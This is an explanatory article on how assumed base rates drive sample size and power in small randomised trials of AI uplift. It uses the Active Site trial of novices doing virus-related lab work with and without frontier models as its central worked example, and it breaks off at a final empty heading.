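# Statistical power and assumed success rates in small human trials of AI uplift

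## How a sample size depends on an assumed success rate

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures uplift, the improvement in people's performance on a task that comes from access to an AI system. Researchers usually divide volunteers at random into a group that works with the AI and a control arm that works without it, typically with ordinary internet search. Economists run such trials to see whether AI makes programmers or customer-service staff more productive. AI developers and governments run them to see whether a model would help someone without training do dangerous things, such as producing a virus. Because chance decides who gets the AI, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck can be attributed to the AI.

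Whether a trial's confidence interval is too wide depends on how many people take part, and researchers have to choose that number before they see any results. To choose it, they need to assume a base rate, which is the share of the control arm that will succeed. Often nobody has given the trial's task to similar people before, so the base rate is a guess.

### Why most uplift studies are small

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies of language models. The interviews covered 16 separate studies, all but one of them randomised trials. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. The median is a rough guide to the field, because the interviewees were recruited largely through one another's recommendations and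 only one worked at an AI company. It is still the best available figure, since most of these studies are reported in little detail and three of the 16 will probably never be published.

Difficulty with recruitment explains much of this. Researchers studying misuse can't recruit attackers, so they use students or professionals instead. Even when researchers can recruit the people they want to study, those people may be expensive. One interviewee, who studied legal work, recruited law students because "lawyers' time at law firms is pretty costly". Some teams settle for a smaller, hand-picked sample because its members vary less and are less likely to drop out.

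Even a large recruitment drive can end in small groups. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights invited over 7,000 people to a study of planning attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 2,000 registered, and 527 produced usable plans. The study had three groups for each weapon type, which left between 35 and 49 people in a group. Recruiting many people is easier where an institution already has the right people in one place. For *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (2026), Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested 673 IT apprentices, recruited through twelve German vocational schools.

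Sources disagree about how far money is the obstacle. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, puts the cost of a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for the model alone) at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that of an uplift study with enough participants at millions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a 153-person laboratory trial, which cost $1.9 million. In an account published by the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), one of the people behind the trial notes that a leading biology benchmark cost more, at $2.9 million. That person sees the obstacle as a shortage of people able to run such trials, since this one occupied a team of four for over a year, and adds that most of the costs are fixed. If so, an extra participant would cost less than the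 average of about $12,400, but still a substantial amount, because volunteers were paid by the hour for some 37 sessions each.

A team also can't easily repeat a trial with a different model. Another interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers ask why the study did not use some other model, as if it were a benchmark, when a rerun would mean recruiting a whole new group of participants. The models of interest also change quickly, and four new frontier models came out while the 153-person trial was under way. METR's account calls for such trials twice a year, while SecureBio thinks researchers can manage about one a year. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) instead compares the advice in the old transcripts with the advice of 2026 models to examine what newer models would have changed.

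A team usually gets one attempt, with a sample it cannot easily enlarge. If the sample is too small for the task, the result will probably not reach significance, and SecureBio warns that readers may take this for "no risk" when the design could not have detected one. Practitioners rarely mention sample size as a difficulty. Paskov and colleagues sort the difficulties by the kind of validity they threaten, but leave out statistical conclusion validity because their interviewees talked about defining and generalising causal effects, not estimating them. Their median sample size of 110 suggests that the omitted category deserves some attention.

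### Significance, power and the standard formula

Suppose the primary outcome, the result the researchers committed in advance to using for their main test, is pass or fail. They calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they observed if the AI made no difference. If that probability is below a chosen threshold, usually 5%, they call the result statistically significant. This threshold, called the significance level, is the rate of false positives they are willing to accept.

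A two-sided test treats a gap in either direction as a finding and splits the 5% evenly, with 2.5% for the AI helping and 2.5% for it hurting. A one-sided test puts the whole 5% on the AI helping. A smaller gap in the AI's favor then counts as a finding, but the researchers can't report harm as one. This matters because AI does not always help, which is why Paskov and colleagues call the term "uplift" a misnomer.

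Power concerns the opposite mistake. It is the probability that the trial gives a significant result if the true effect has a stated size. A trial with 90% power for a certain effect will miss that effect one time in ten. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, a guide for heart surgeons, give 80% and 90% as the conventional choices. They also give the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Write p₀ for the success rate in the control arm, p₁ for the success rate with AI, and p̄ for the average of the two. The number of people in each arm is then

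n = [ zα √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + zβ √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The two z-values come from the bell-shaped normal curve. For a one-sided 5% test, zα is 1.645, the point below which 95% of the curve lies. For 90% power, zβ is 1.282, the point below which 90% lies. A stricter significance level or higher power means a larger z-value, and so requires more people.

The square roots measure noise. When each person either passes or fails, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). It is greatest at 50%, where individual results are hardest to predict, and falls towards zero when nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone passes. The root next to zα gives the noise if the AI makes no difference and both arms share the average rate p̄. The root next to zβ gives the noise if each arm has the different rate the researchers expect. The denominator is the square of the difference they hope to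 detect, so detecting half the effect takes about four times as many people, as Hickey and colleagues note.

In a hypothetical trial, the designers expect 20% of the control arm and 40% of the AI arm to succeed. They choose a one-sided test at the 5% level and 90% power.

- The average rate is 0.3. The root next to zα is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.648, and 1.645 times that is 1.066.
- The root next to zβ is √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.632, and 1.282 times that is 0.811.
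- The sum is 1.877 and its square is 3.52. Dividing by 0.2², which is 0.04, gives 88.

The trial needs about 88 people per arm, or 176 in all. A two-sided test would raise the figure to about 108 per arm, while keeping the one-sided test and accepting 80% power would lower it to 64. Detecting a rise from 20% to only 30% would require about 319 per arm. Paskov and colleagues found a median study size of 110 people. With participants split evenly, a study of that size would have about 75% power for the original comparison of 20% with 40%.

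### The same trial with a base rate of 5%

Now suppose the trial has already run with 88 people per arm, but the task is harder than the designers thought and only 5% of people succeed without AI. What was the trial's power?

The same formula can be rearranged to solve for power. *The fallacy of enrolling only high-risk subjects in cancer prevention trials* gives this version, which subtracts the smallest difference that would count as significant from the true difference, divides the result by the noise, and converts it to power using the normal curve. But the designers must first state the true difference they now expect. They had planned for a change "from 20% to 40%", and there are three common ways to apply that to a base rate of 5%.

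The plan assumes a success rate of 20% without AI and 40% with it. The risk difference is the rate with AI minus the rate without it, which is 20 percentage points. The risk ratio is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it, which is 2. (The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually a bad one.) The odds ratio is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it, where odds are successes divided by failures. The odds are 2/3 with AI and 1/4 without it, so the odds ratio is 2.67. These three numbers describe the same effect when the rate without AI is 20%, but if that rate were 5%, the risk difference would imply a success rate of 25% with AI, the risk ratio 10%, and the odds ratio about 12%.

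| What carries over from the plan | Success without AI | Success with AI | True difference, in points | Smallest significant difference, in points | Power with 88 per arm | People per arm for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (the plan itself) | 20% | 40% | 20 | 11.4 | 90% | 88 |
| Risk difference of 20 points | 5% | 25% | 20 | 8.9 | 98% | 53 |
| Odds ratio of 2.67 | 5% | 12.3% | 7.3 | 7.0 | 53% | 252 |
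| Risk ratio of 2 | 5% | 10% | 5 | 6.5 | 35% | 474 |

If the 20-point difference holds despite the mistaken base rate, the trial has more power than planned, because the variance of each result is smaller when the success rate is near zero. If the risk ratio holds instead, the smallest significant difference falls from 11.4 points to 6.5, but the true difference falls from 20 points to 5. The trial would then reach significance only if chance made the observed difference larger than the true one. If the odds ratio holds, the true difference is just above the smallest significant one, and the trial has only slightly more than a 50% chance of a significant result.

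The formula shows the same thing. *The weakness of fragility index exposed*, a study of trials in brain injury, writes it in terms of the base rate P and the risk ratio R, so the difference in the denominator becomes P(R − 1). As P falls, the noise shrinks roughly with the square root of P, but the difference shrinks with P itself. For a fixed risk ratio, the number of people required therefore grows roughly as one over the base rate. In the invented trial it grows faster, from 88 to 474 for a fourfold drop, because 20% and 40% are too large for the approximation to hold well. Requirements of this order are common in surgery. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* calculates that comparing 5% with 10% takes 433 patients per arm, for a two-sided test with only 80% power.

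Statistics alone cannot tell a designer which of the three to believe, because the answer depends on why the base rate came out low. Imagine that success takes two steps, planning and hands-on work, and that the AI helps only with the planning. Suppose 40% of people get the plan right without AI and 80% with it, and half of those with a good plan can carry it out. The success rates are then 20% and 40%, as in the invented trial. If the hands-on work turns out to be much harder, so that only one in eight people with a good plan can do it, the rates fall to 5% and 10%. The risk ratio is still 2, and power is 35%. If instead planning is harder than expected, and only 10% manage it alone while 80% still manage it with the AI, the rates become 5% and 40%. The difference grows to 35 points, and the trial is almost certain to detect it.

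Some evidence supports the second pattern. Brosch and colleagues found that AI tended to help apprentices most on the tasks they did worst without it, and that it raised their results by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training. But these were IT tasks, where the AI can supply most of the answer. It seems unwise to expect the same on manual tasks that the AI cannot do for people. For those, a designer would do better to assume a constant ratio, or at best a constant odds ratio, and treat a constant difference as the optimistic case.

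*Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* deals with trials that test whether a new treatment is acceptably close to an old one. It advises investigators to make their assumption explicit by shifting the control rate a little and asking what limit they would then accept in the other arm. For example, investigators who accept a rise from 5% to 10% should say whether, starting from 3%, the limit would be 8%, which keeps the difference the same, or 6%, which keeps the ratio the same. In the paper's example, this choice changes the sample size from 400 to 832 per arm, with the assumed rates unchanged. Investigators planning an uplift trial can ask the same question, although the setting is different.

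Saying that a trial has 90% power is therefore incomplete. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for the safety tests that AI developers publish, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recommend that uplift studies make clear what they do and do not have the power to detect. A useful statement of power must give both the effect and the assumed base rate, and ideally say how the detectable effect would change if that rate were wrong.

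Statisticians call the base rate a nuisance parameter, meaning a quantity that the calculation needs but the trial isn't meant to study. Holzhauer and Weber, in *Nuisance parameters, expected power and the "significance threshold"*, suggest averaging the power over the parameter's plausible values while keeping the effect fixed. Their example is a Parkinson's disease trial in which the nuisance parameter is the spread of patients' results. The trial has 90% power if the spread is exactly as assumed, but 81% on average once they allow for how much it varied across seven earlier trials. The drop in power can be larger in the invented uplift trial. A designer who thinks base rates of 20% and 5% are equally likely, and who expects the AI to double success in either case, has an average power of about 62%. Holzhauer and Weber add that the effect itself is also uncertain, and that a medical trial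 planned at 90% power commonly has a real chance of success between 40% and 70%.

### Few successes and exact tests

All of these figures use the normal curve to approximate the number of successes, which works well when there are plenty of both successes and failures. With a base rate of 5%, a control arm of 88 people will have four or five successes on average. A smooth, symmetrical curve fits such a small count badly, because the count can only be a whole number, cannot go below zero, and has a skewed distribution. Researchers who expect so few successes generally use an exact test, which works from the counts themselves.

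The best known is Fisher's exact test. Researchers treat the total number of successes as fixed. If the AI made no difference, random assignment alone would determine how those successes were split between the two arms. The p-value is the probability that such a split would favour the AI arm at least as much as the actual result did. The calculation involves no approximation, even when the numbers are small.

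Suppose the invented trial ends with 12 successes, nine with AI and three without. The normal approximation gives a one-sided p-value of 3.6%, which is below the 5% threshold, but Fisher's exact test gives 6.6%. The next more lopsided split, ten against two, has an exact p-value of 1.6%. Because no split falls between these two, a test that must stay under 5% has an actual false-alarm rate of 1.6% when there are 12 successes in all. The actual rate also falls below 5% at every other total, by varying amounts. If the true success rate is 5% in both arms, Fisher's test with 88 people per arm gives a false alarm only about 2.4% of the time, half the nominal 5%.

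Fisher's test gives fewer false alarms, but it also detects real effects less often. If AI raises success from 5% to 10%, the 88-per-arm trial has about 25% power with Fisher's test, compared with the 35% that the normal formula gives. The loss is smaller when successes are plentiful, because the possible p-values are then closer together. Some other exact tests, such as Barnard's, do not treat the total number of successes as fixed, and they recover part of the lost power. A designer who expects only a handful of successes therefore needs to calculate power for the test that will be used in the analysis, either by going through all the possible counts or by simulating the trial many times.

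## The Active Site laboratory trial and its sample size

A real trial turned out much like the invented one. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and enrolled 153 people. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. Their paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gives enough detail to trace the shortfall to particular assumptions.

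### What the participants did

The Active Site trial tested whether AI would help beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless stand-ins for anything dangerous. The team recruited adults around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before the team randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI.

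The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. People in the control arm could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but not post in them, and the team blocked every AI tool it knew of. People in the AI arm could do the same and also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. These initially included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was also available for the last two weeks. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which arm each came from.

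The trial had five tasks: micropipetting (a warm-up), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The primary outcome was success at all three of cell culture, cloning and virus production, which the team called the core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, explains that all three were required because someone who fails at any one of them would fail to make a virus. In the trial, however, a participant who failed at cloning could still succeed at virus production, because staff supplied the DNA for it. But nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture.

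### Where 75 people per arm came from

To set the sample size, Hong and colleagues estimated a base rate for the whole sequence from success rates for the individual tasks. Based on what they call pilot simulations, they assumed that 53% of the control arm would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production. For the AI arm, they assumed 58%, 85.5% and 63%.

Multiplying three rates gives the share of people who succeed at all three only if the tasks are independent, meaning that success at one has no bearing on success at another. The team thought this unlikely for cell culture and virus production, and assumed a correlation of 0.40 between them. A correlation of 0 would mean independence, and a correlation of 1 would mean that exactly the same people succeed at both. For two pass-or-fail tasks with success rates a and b and correlation ρ, the share who succeed at both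 is

ab + ρ √(a(1 − a)) √(b(1 − b))

The calculation then runs as follows.

- In the control arm, ab is 0.53 × 0.42 = 0.223. The two roots are 0.499 and 0.494, and 0.40 times their product is 0.099. The sum is 0.321, so 32.1% succeed at both tasks. Multiplying by 0.585 for cloning gives 18.8%.
- In the AI arm, ab is 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.365. The roots are 0.494 and 0.483, which adds 0.095. The sum is 0.461, and multiplying by 0.855 gives 39.4%.

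The calculated control figure, 18.8%, matches the paper's. The calculated AI figure is 39.4%, a point below the printed 40.4%. Rounding in the inputs is too small to explain the gap, so the printed figure may be a mistake, but it had little effect. With 18.8% and 40.4%, a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, the standard formula gives 75 people per arm, as the team reported. With 39.4% it gives about 82, and the 153 people who enrolled would still have provided 88% power.

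The assumptions about AI matter more than the slip. The team assumed that AI would raise the success rate by about a tenth for cell culture and by about half for both cloning and virus production. If the tasks were independent, these gains would multiply the success rate for the whole sequence by 2.4. With the assumed correlation between tasks, the factor is 2.15. A designer who finds each gain believable may not notice that the combined effect is very large, and this large effect made 75 people per arm look like enough.

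The assumed correlation between tasks was also a guess, and the required sample size depends on it. If the three tasks are independent, the same task rates give a 13.0% chance of completing all three in the control arm and 31.2% in the treatment arm, and the requirement rises to about 87 people per arm. The control arm's task rates are compatible with any base rate from zero, if different people succeed at different tasks, to 42%, if everyone who manages virus production also manages the other two. The team therefore could not have worked out the base rate from the task rates alone, even if it had known them exactly.

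### The result

Five of the 76 people in the control arm completed the core sequence, as did four of the 77 in the AI arm. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is 0.759. With five successes in the control arm, the result would have been significant at the 5% level only if at least 13 people in the AI arm had succeeded, which is about two and a half times the control arm's success rate.

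Because the base rate was lower than the team had planned for, the trial ruled out the planned effect as a risk difference but not as a risk ratio. The planned risk difference was 21.6 percentage points, well above the interval for the observed difference (−9.9 to 6.9 points). The planned risk ratio was 2.15, which lies inside the interval for the observed ratio. The trial therefore gives good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable an extra fifth of beginners to do this work in eight weeks, but very little evidence on whether they doubled a small chance of success.

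Active Site gives general readers a narrower range for the uplift, 0.69 to 2.4. That range comes from a statistical model that also uses data from the other tasks, and the test on the primary outcome does not support it by itself.

### Which assumptions failed

The table sets what the team assumed beside what happened, counting everyone whom the team randomised.

| Task | Internet, assumed | Internet, observed | With AI, assumed | With AI, observed | Risk ratio, assumed | Risk ratio, observed (95% interval) |
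|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% (42 of 76) | 58% | 68.8% (53 of 77) | 1.09 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% (14 of 76) | 85.5% | 15.6% (12 of 77) | 1.46 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% (9 of 76) | 63% | 18.2% (14 of 77) | 1.50 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 40.4% | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 2.15 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

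The assumed control rate for cell culture was almost exactly right. The whole error came from cloning and virus production, where control rates were less than a third of what the team had assumed. Either error alone would have been enough to undermine the plan. The team's own method would have given a base rate of 5.9% instead of 18.8% if only the cloning rate had been wrong, and the base rate could not have been above 6.9% if only the virus production rate had been wrong.

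Hong and colleagues write that baseline success in cell culture was "much higher" than anticipated, and that this challenges the idea that beginners need a mentor to learn such work. Yet the observed rate of 55.3% was close to the 53% they had assumed in their own power calculation. It is a little odd that they thought they had overrated the difficulty of only this task, since it was the only one for which their planning figure held up. Perhaps they were comparing the result with the common opinion of biologists rather than with their own figure.

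The virus production results bear on whether to carry over a difference or a ratio. The team assumed a difference of 21 points and a ratio of 1.50. The base rate was less than a third of the assumed one, and the observed difference was only 6.3 points, but the ratio was 1.54. One would expect this if AI multiplies a beginner's chances by a fixed factor. The agreement may well be luck, since the interval for the ratio extends from 0.72 to 3.29, and the assumed ratio did not hold at all for cloning.

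### How errors multiply along a chain

When someone has to succeed at several independent tasks, the overall success rate is the product of the task rates, so relative errors in those rates multiply too. Suppose a designer assumes a 60% success rate for each of three tasks and the true rate is 45%. Each assumption is too high by a third, but the designer expects an overall rate of 22% when the true one is 9%, an overestimate by a factor of 2.4. With five tasks the factor would be 4.2. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, but a team that is too optimistic about beginners in general will tend to be too optimistic about every task.

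In the control arm, the observed success rates for cell culture, cloning and virus production were 1.04, 0.31 and 0.28 times the assumed rates, which multiply to 0.09. If the tasks had been independent, the base rate would have fallen from 13.0% on the team's assumptions to 1.2%, and one person out of 76 would have been expected to finish, but five did.

The rule that only people who had succeeded at cell culture could try virus production explains a little of this. Everyone who succeeded at virus production had therefore also succeeded at cell culture, so the calculation doesn't need a separate success rate for cell culture. The expected rate is then 11.8% times 18.4%, or 2.2%, which is still only one or two people.

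The rest of the gap arose because the same people tended to succeed at both cloning and virus production. In the control arm, five of the nine people who succeeded at virus production also succeeded at cloning (56%), compared with nine of the other 67 (13%). Chance would produce an overlap at least this large only about 1% of the time. In their formula, the team had assumed zero correlation between the two tasks, but it was about 0.35 in the control arm and about 0.17 in the AI arm. Both estimates are very imprecise because only four people completed the sequence.

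Some participants were presumably better than others at teaching themselves laboratory work. Results from the control arm offer some support for this, as people who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had about twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Prior biology experience made no detectable difference, but the team had deliberately recruited people with almost none.

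The plan suffered less than it might have because success was concentrated in the same people. The base rate fell by a factor of three, when the task rates alone would have implied a factor of ten. A designer can't count on such luck, and estimating the correlation between successes on different tasks requires watching the same people attempt all of them. Piloting each task on different people gives the three success rates but not the correlation, which can change the base rate several-fold.

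### Signs of trouble during the trial

The team adjusted the rules more than once. By the second day, so few participants had met the micropipetting standard that the team introduced a looser one for moving on to the next tasks. Anyone who still fell short on the tenth day could move on anyway. By the end, about four in five participants had met the original standard, though many had used up laboratory time reaching it.

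For cloning, the team cut the required yield to a fifth before any participant had submitted a sample, because the original figure did not fit the capacity of the equipment they had supplied. For virus production, they cut the threshold for success to a fifth after the participants had finished, but before the investigators and analysts knew which arm each participant had been in. The team said they made this change because they had given participants only small quantities of material, and they based the new threshold on what their own staff could achieve.

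These changes do not seem to have favoured either arm, but they affect the comparison with the plan. The 42% success rate the team assumed for virus production presumably referred to the original, stricter threshold, while the observed 11.8% is the share who met the easier one. Under the original threshold, the shortfall from the assumed rate would have been at least as large.

The low number of successes also led Hong and colleagues to change their statistical test. Their preregistration named a two-proportion z-test, which relies on a normal approximation. By the time they wrote the detailed analysis plan, they could see that there were too few successes for that approximation, so they switched to Fisher's exact test. They were still blind to the arms, so they could not have chosen the test to suit the result. The switch did not change the conclusion on the primary outcome, because the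 z-test also gives a non-significant p-value, about 0.64.

The switch to Fisher's test, which the rare outcome had made necessary, also changed the result for cell culture. The team applied the test to every outcome, including this one, where 95 people had succeeded and the normal approximation works well. Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.059, just above the significance threshold, while the simplest z-test gives about 0.042 on the same counts. The trial's clearest sign of uplift therefore went from significant to non-significant. This change deserves little weight, because cell culture was one of several secondary outcomes and the team did not correct for testing several. Under either test, the data point to a moderate benefit with a good deal of uncertainty.

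### People who missed sessions

The team set an attendance threshold of 35 of the 39 sessions. Twenty-five people missed it, 12 in the control arm and 13 in the AI arm, some because they dropped out early. The main analysis kept them in their randomly assigned arms. This is standard practice because the people who leave may differ between the arms, so removing them would undo the randomisation.

Hong and colleagues write that they treated the 25 as "non-completers", but they still counted the cell culture successes of some of them. Among all 153 people, 42 in the control arm and 53 in the AI arm succeeded at cell culture. Among the 128 who met the threshold, 40 and 51 did. Four of the 25, two in each arm, must therefore have been counted as successes.

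None of the 25 participants completed the core sequence. Excluding them raises the success rates only to 7.8% without AI and 6.3% with it, so poor attendance explains about one point of the twelve-point shortfall. The effect is larger for cell culture, where the rates become 62.5% and 79.7% and the p-value drops to 0.025. The cell culture result is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason that the main analysis included everyone.

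The team needed 150 people and aimed for 160 to allow for dropouts. Adding people in this way makes up for dropouts whom the analysis excludes. But if dropouts stay in the analysis and nearly always fail, they also lower both success rates and shrink the difference between them. If the planned success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% had been right for people who stayed, and 16% had left, as happened here, the rates over everyone would have been 15.8% and 33.9%. The trial would then have needed about 95 people per arm, or 190 in all.

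### Why so few people succeeded

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was underpowered, which they attribute to lower completion rates than they had expected. They think the tasks were considerably harder for beginners than expert consultation and pilot testing had suggested. They recommend larger pilots, or longer trials that give people enough time to finish. Active Site adds that the team deliberately made the conditions hard, with minimal instructions.

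Limited time seems to be part of the explanation. In the control arm, half the participants had succeeded at cell culture by about 45 days after that task opened, and the trial ended eight days later. Participants could not start virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture, so half the arm had about a week for it or no time at all. In the AI arm, half had succeeded at cell culture two weeks earlier, by 31 days. A team that correctly estimated how many beginners can do each task when they have time to concentrate on it would still have overestimated how many can do all three in eight weeks. It is less clear that time explains the cloning results, since that task opened early and did not depend on cell culture.

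Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may also partly explain the low uplift. They went through the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see where people had failed at cloning. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials, but the notebooks show that only 29 used a correct combination and a suitable method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, which suggested that people knew what to do but lacked the manual skill. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and the models had often given wrong advice at a step that involves no manual work. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

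This weakens the argument that hands-on skill is what keeps beginners from succeeding, but it does much less to support the assumed cloning rate of 85.5%. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 32% of the arm would have succeeded. That is probably an overestimate, because people who worked out the right materials may also have been better at lab work. Bad advice from AI also can't explain why only 18.4% of the control arm succeeded, since that arm had no AI, so the base rate was wrong for reasons unrelated to the models.

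### A repeat with newer models

As of early December 2026, no team seems to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models, though Active Site has said it is committed to repeating and refining the method. The designers of a repeat would not have to guess the base rate from pilots, because the first trial measured it. METR's account of the trial lists this measurement among its main achievements, because experts had disagreed strongly about what beginners can do without AI.

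The new baseline of 6.6% is better than a guess, but it is based on only five people who succeeded. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 14.5%, which excludes the 18.8% assumed in the original plan but not the 12% that forecasters had predicted. A new trial that kept the planned risk ratio of 2.15, a one-sided test and 90% power would need about 275 people per arm if the base rate were 6.6%, about 105 if it were 14.5%, and nearly 700 if it were 3%.

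A repeat trial's chance of detecting an effect also depends on how much the models have improved. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked forecasters to imagine a repeat with the same design, tasks and sample size. After the forecasters learned the 2025 result, their median forecast for the AI arm's success rate was 7% in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. If the control arm stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need about 700 people per arm to detect a difference if the AI arm reached 11%. If the AI arm reached only 7%, it would need around 68,000 per arm, which is too many to be practical.

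A larger uplift would be easier to detect. METR's account gives 15 percentage points as an example of an uplift that would have clear policy implications. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 21.6% takes about 90 people per arm, and a repeat of the original size would have about 85% power by the normal formula and somewhat less with Fisher's test. A team with a budget for 150 people could reasonably repeat the trial to find out whether AI had become dramatically more helpful, provided it said beforehand that the trial could not reliably detect a doubling.

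The same account also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out. The aim is to keep the evidence up to date, but such a trial would also improve the estimate of the base rate. Each new group working without AI would add data to an estimate that now rests on five successes, and the team could adjust its recruitment as the estimate improved.

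## What experts and forecasters expected of the same trial

Forecasters and experts, like the trial team, expected too much of beginners with AI. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, asked 77 people what share of each arm would complete all three core tasks. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Parry and colleagues report a median forecast of 12% for the control arm and 27% for the AI arm, against actual rates of 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists' medians were the highest, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters' were the lowest, at 8% and 16%.

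### Turning the forecasts into designs

Each pair of forecasts gives the two success rates used in the standard sample-size formula. The table shows how many people a trial based on those rates would have needed for 90% power with a one-sided 5% test. The last column gives the power of a trial with 76 people per arm, roughly the size Active Site ran, if the forecasts had been right.

| Whose expectation | Internet only | With AI | Difference, in points | Risk ratio | People per arm for 90% power | Power with 76 per arm |
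|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial team's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.15 | 75 | 90% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 | 118 | 76% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.00 | about 280 | 45% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.33 | about 390 | 36% |

A trial based on the superforecasters' predictions would have needed nearly four times as many people as Active Site planned for. The virologists predicted the highest success rates for beginners, but a trial based on their forecasts would have to be even larger. This is because they expected AI to add only ten percentage points, and individual results vary much more at success rates of 30% to 40% than at 8%. Optimism about beginners therefore doesn't by itself make a trial too small. Active Site also assumed that AI would add more percentage points than any of the groups' median forecasts implied.

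Parry and colleagues took the median of each question separately, so the two medians behind these sample sizes may not match any one forecaster's expectations. For example, three forecasters might expect AI to raise success from 5% to 27%, from 12% to 13%, and from 40% to 45%. The medians are 12% without AI and 27% with it, a rise that none of the three expects. With 76 people per arm, power calculated from the medians is 76%, while power calculated from each forecaster's own answers is 98%, 7% and 15%, an average of about 40%. A designer who uses a survey like this should calculate power from each person's pair of answers and then average the results.

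### How far to trust the ranking of the groups

Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between groups are noisy because the groups were small. They compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with the two expert groups combined. None of the four comparisons was significant at the 5% level. The closest was the virologists' higher forecast for the AI arm (p = 0.065). For the control arm, the p-value was 0.727 even though the median forecast was 8% among superforecasters and 20% among experts. The test compares averages, and a few superforecasters with very high answers could have brought the two groups' averages close together.

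They also used a bootstrap, which draws many new samples at random from the answers already collected and checks how often a pattern recurs. Superforecasters came lowest, biosecurity experts next and virologists highest in more than 75% of these samples. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that the ordering is robust, which seems a little generous, since it could have failed in almost a quarter of the samples.

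A more basic problem, which a larger survey would not have fixed, is that all 77 people were predicting one trial. Its success rates turned out low, so anyone who expected beginners to do badly would have predicted well, whether or not they had good reasons. The institute also scored people on 12 questions with known answers, and the best 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Most of those questions probably concerned this trial, and if so, they hardly amount to 12 separate tests of skill. Parry and colleagues themselves decline to conclude from a single result that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject.

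### The forecasts came too late to set the sample size

The trial paper's discussion could easily give the impression that these forecasts helped determine the number of participants. Hong and colleagues give the planned rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, then the forecasts of 12% and 27%, and then write that "therefore" they needed about 75 people per arm.

The forecasts could not have determined the trial's sample size. Active Site first contacted the institute about the trial in August 2025, but the team had randomised all 153 participants in a single batch before the eight weeks of laboratory work, which ran from 26 June to 22 August. Rates of 12% and 27% would also have required 118 people per arm, not 75. In their methods section, Hong and colleagues derive the sample size from pilot simulations alone.

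The "expert consultation" that the trial's researchers partly blame for misjudging the tasks must have been separate from the survey. Most of the wider group surveyed would have given a lower base rate than the one in the plan.

Even late forecasts are useful. In its account of the trial, METR recommends registering predictions in advance because they give readers something to compare the result with. Here the late forecasts show that a result without statistical significance still surprised most of the people who had thought about the question. Three months after the first survey, the institute questioned its respondents again, and 65 answered. After learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 did not change it.

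### Wrong about beginners, or wrong about AI?

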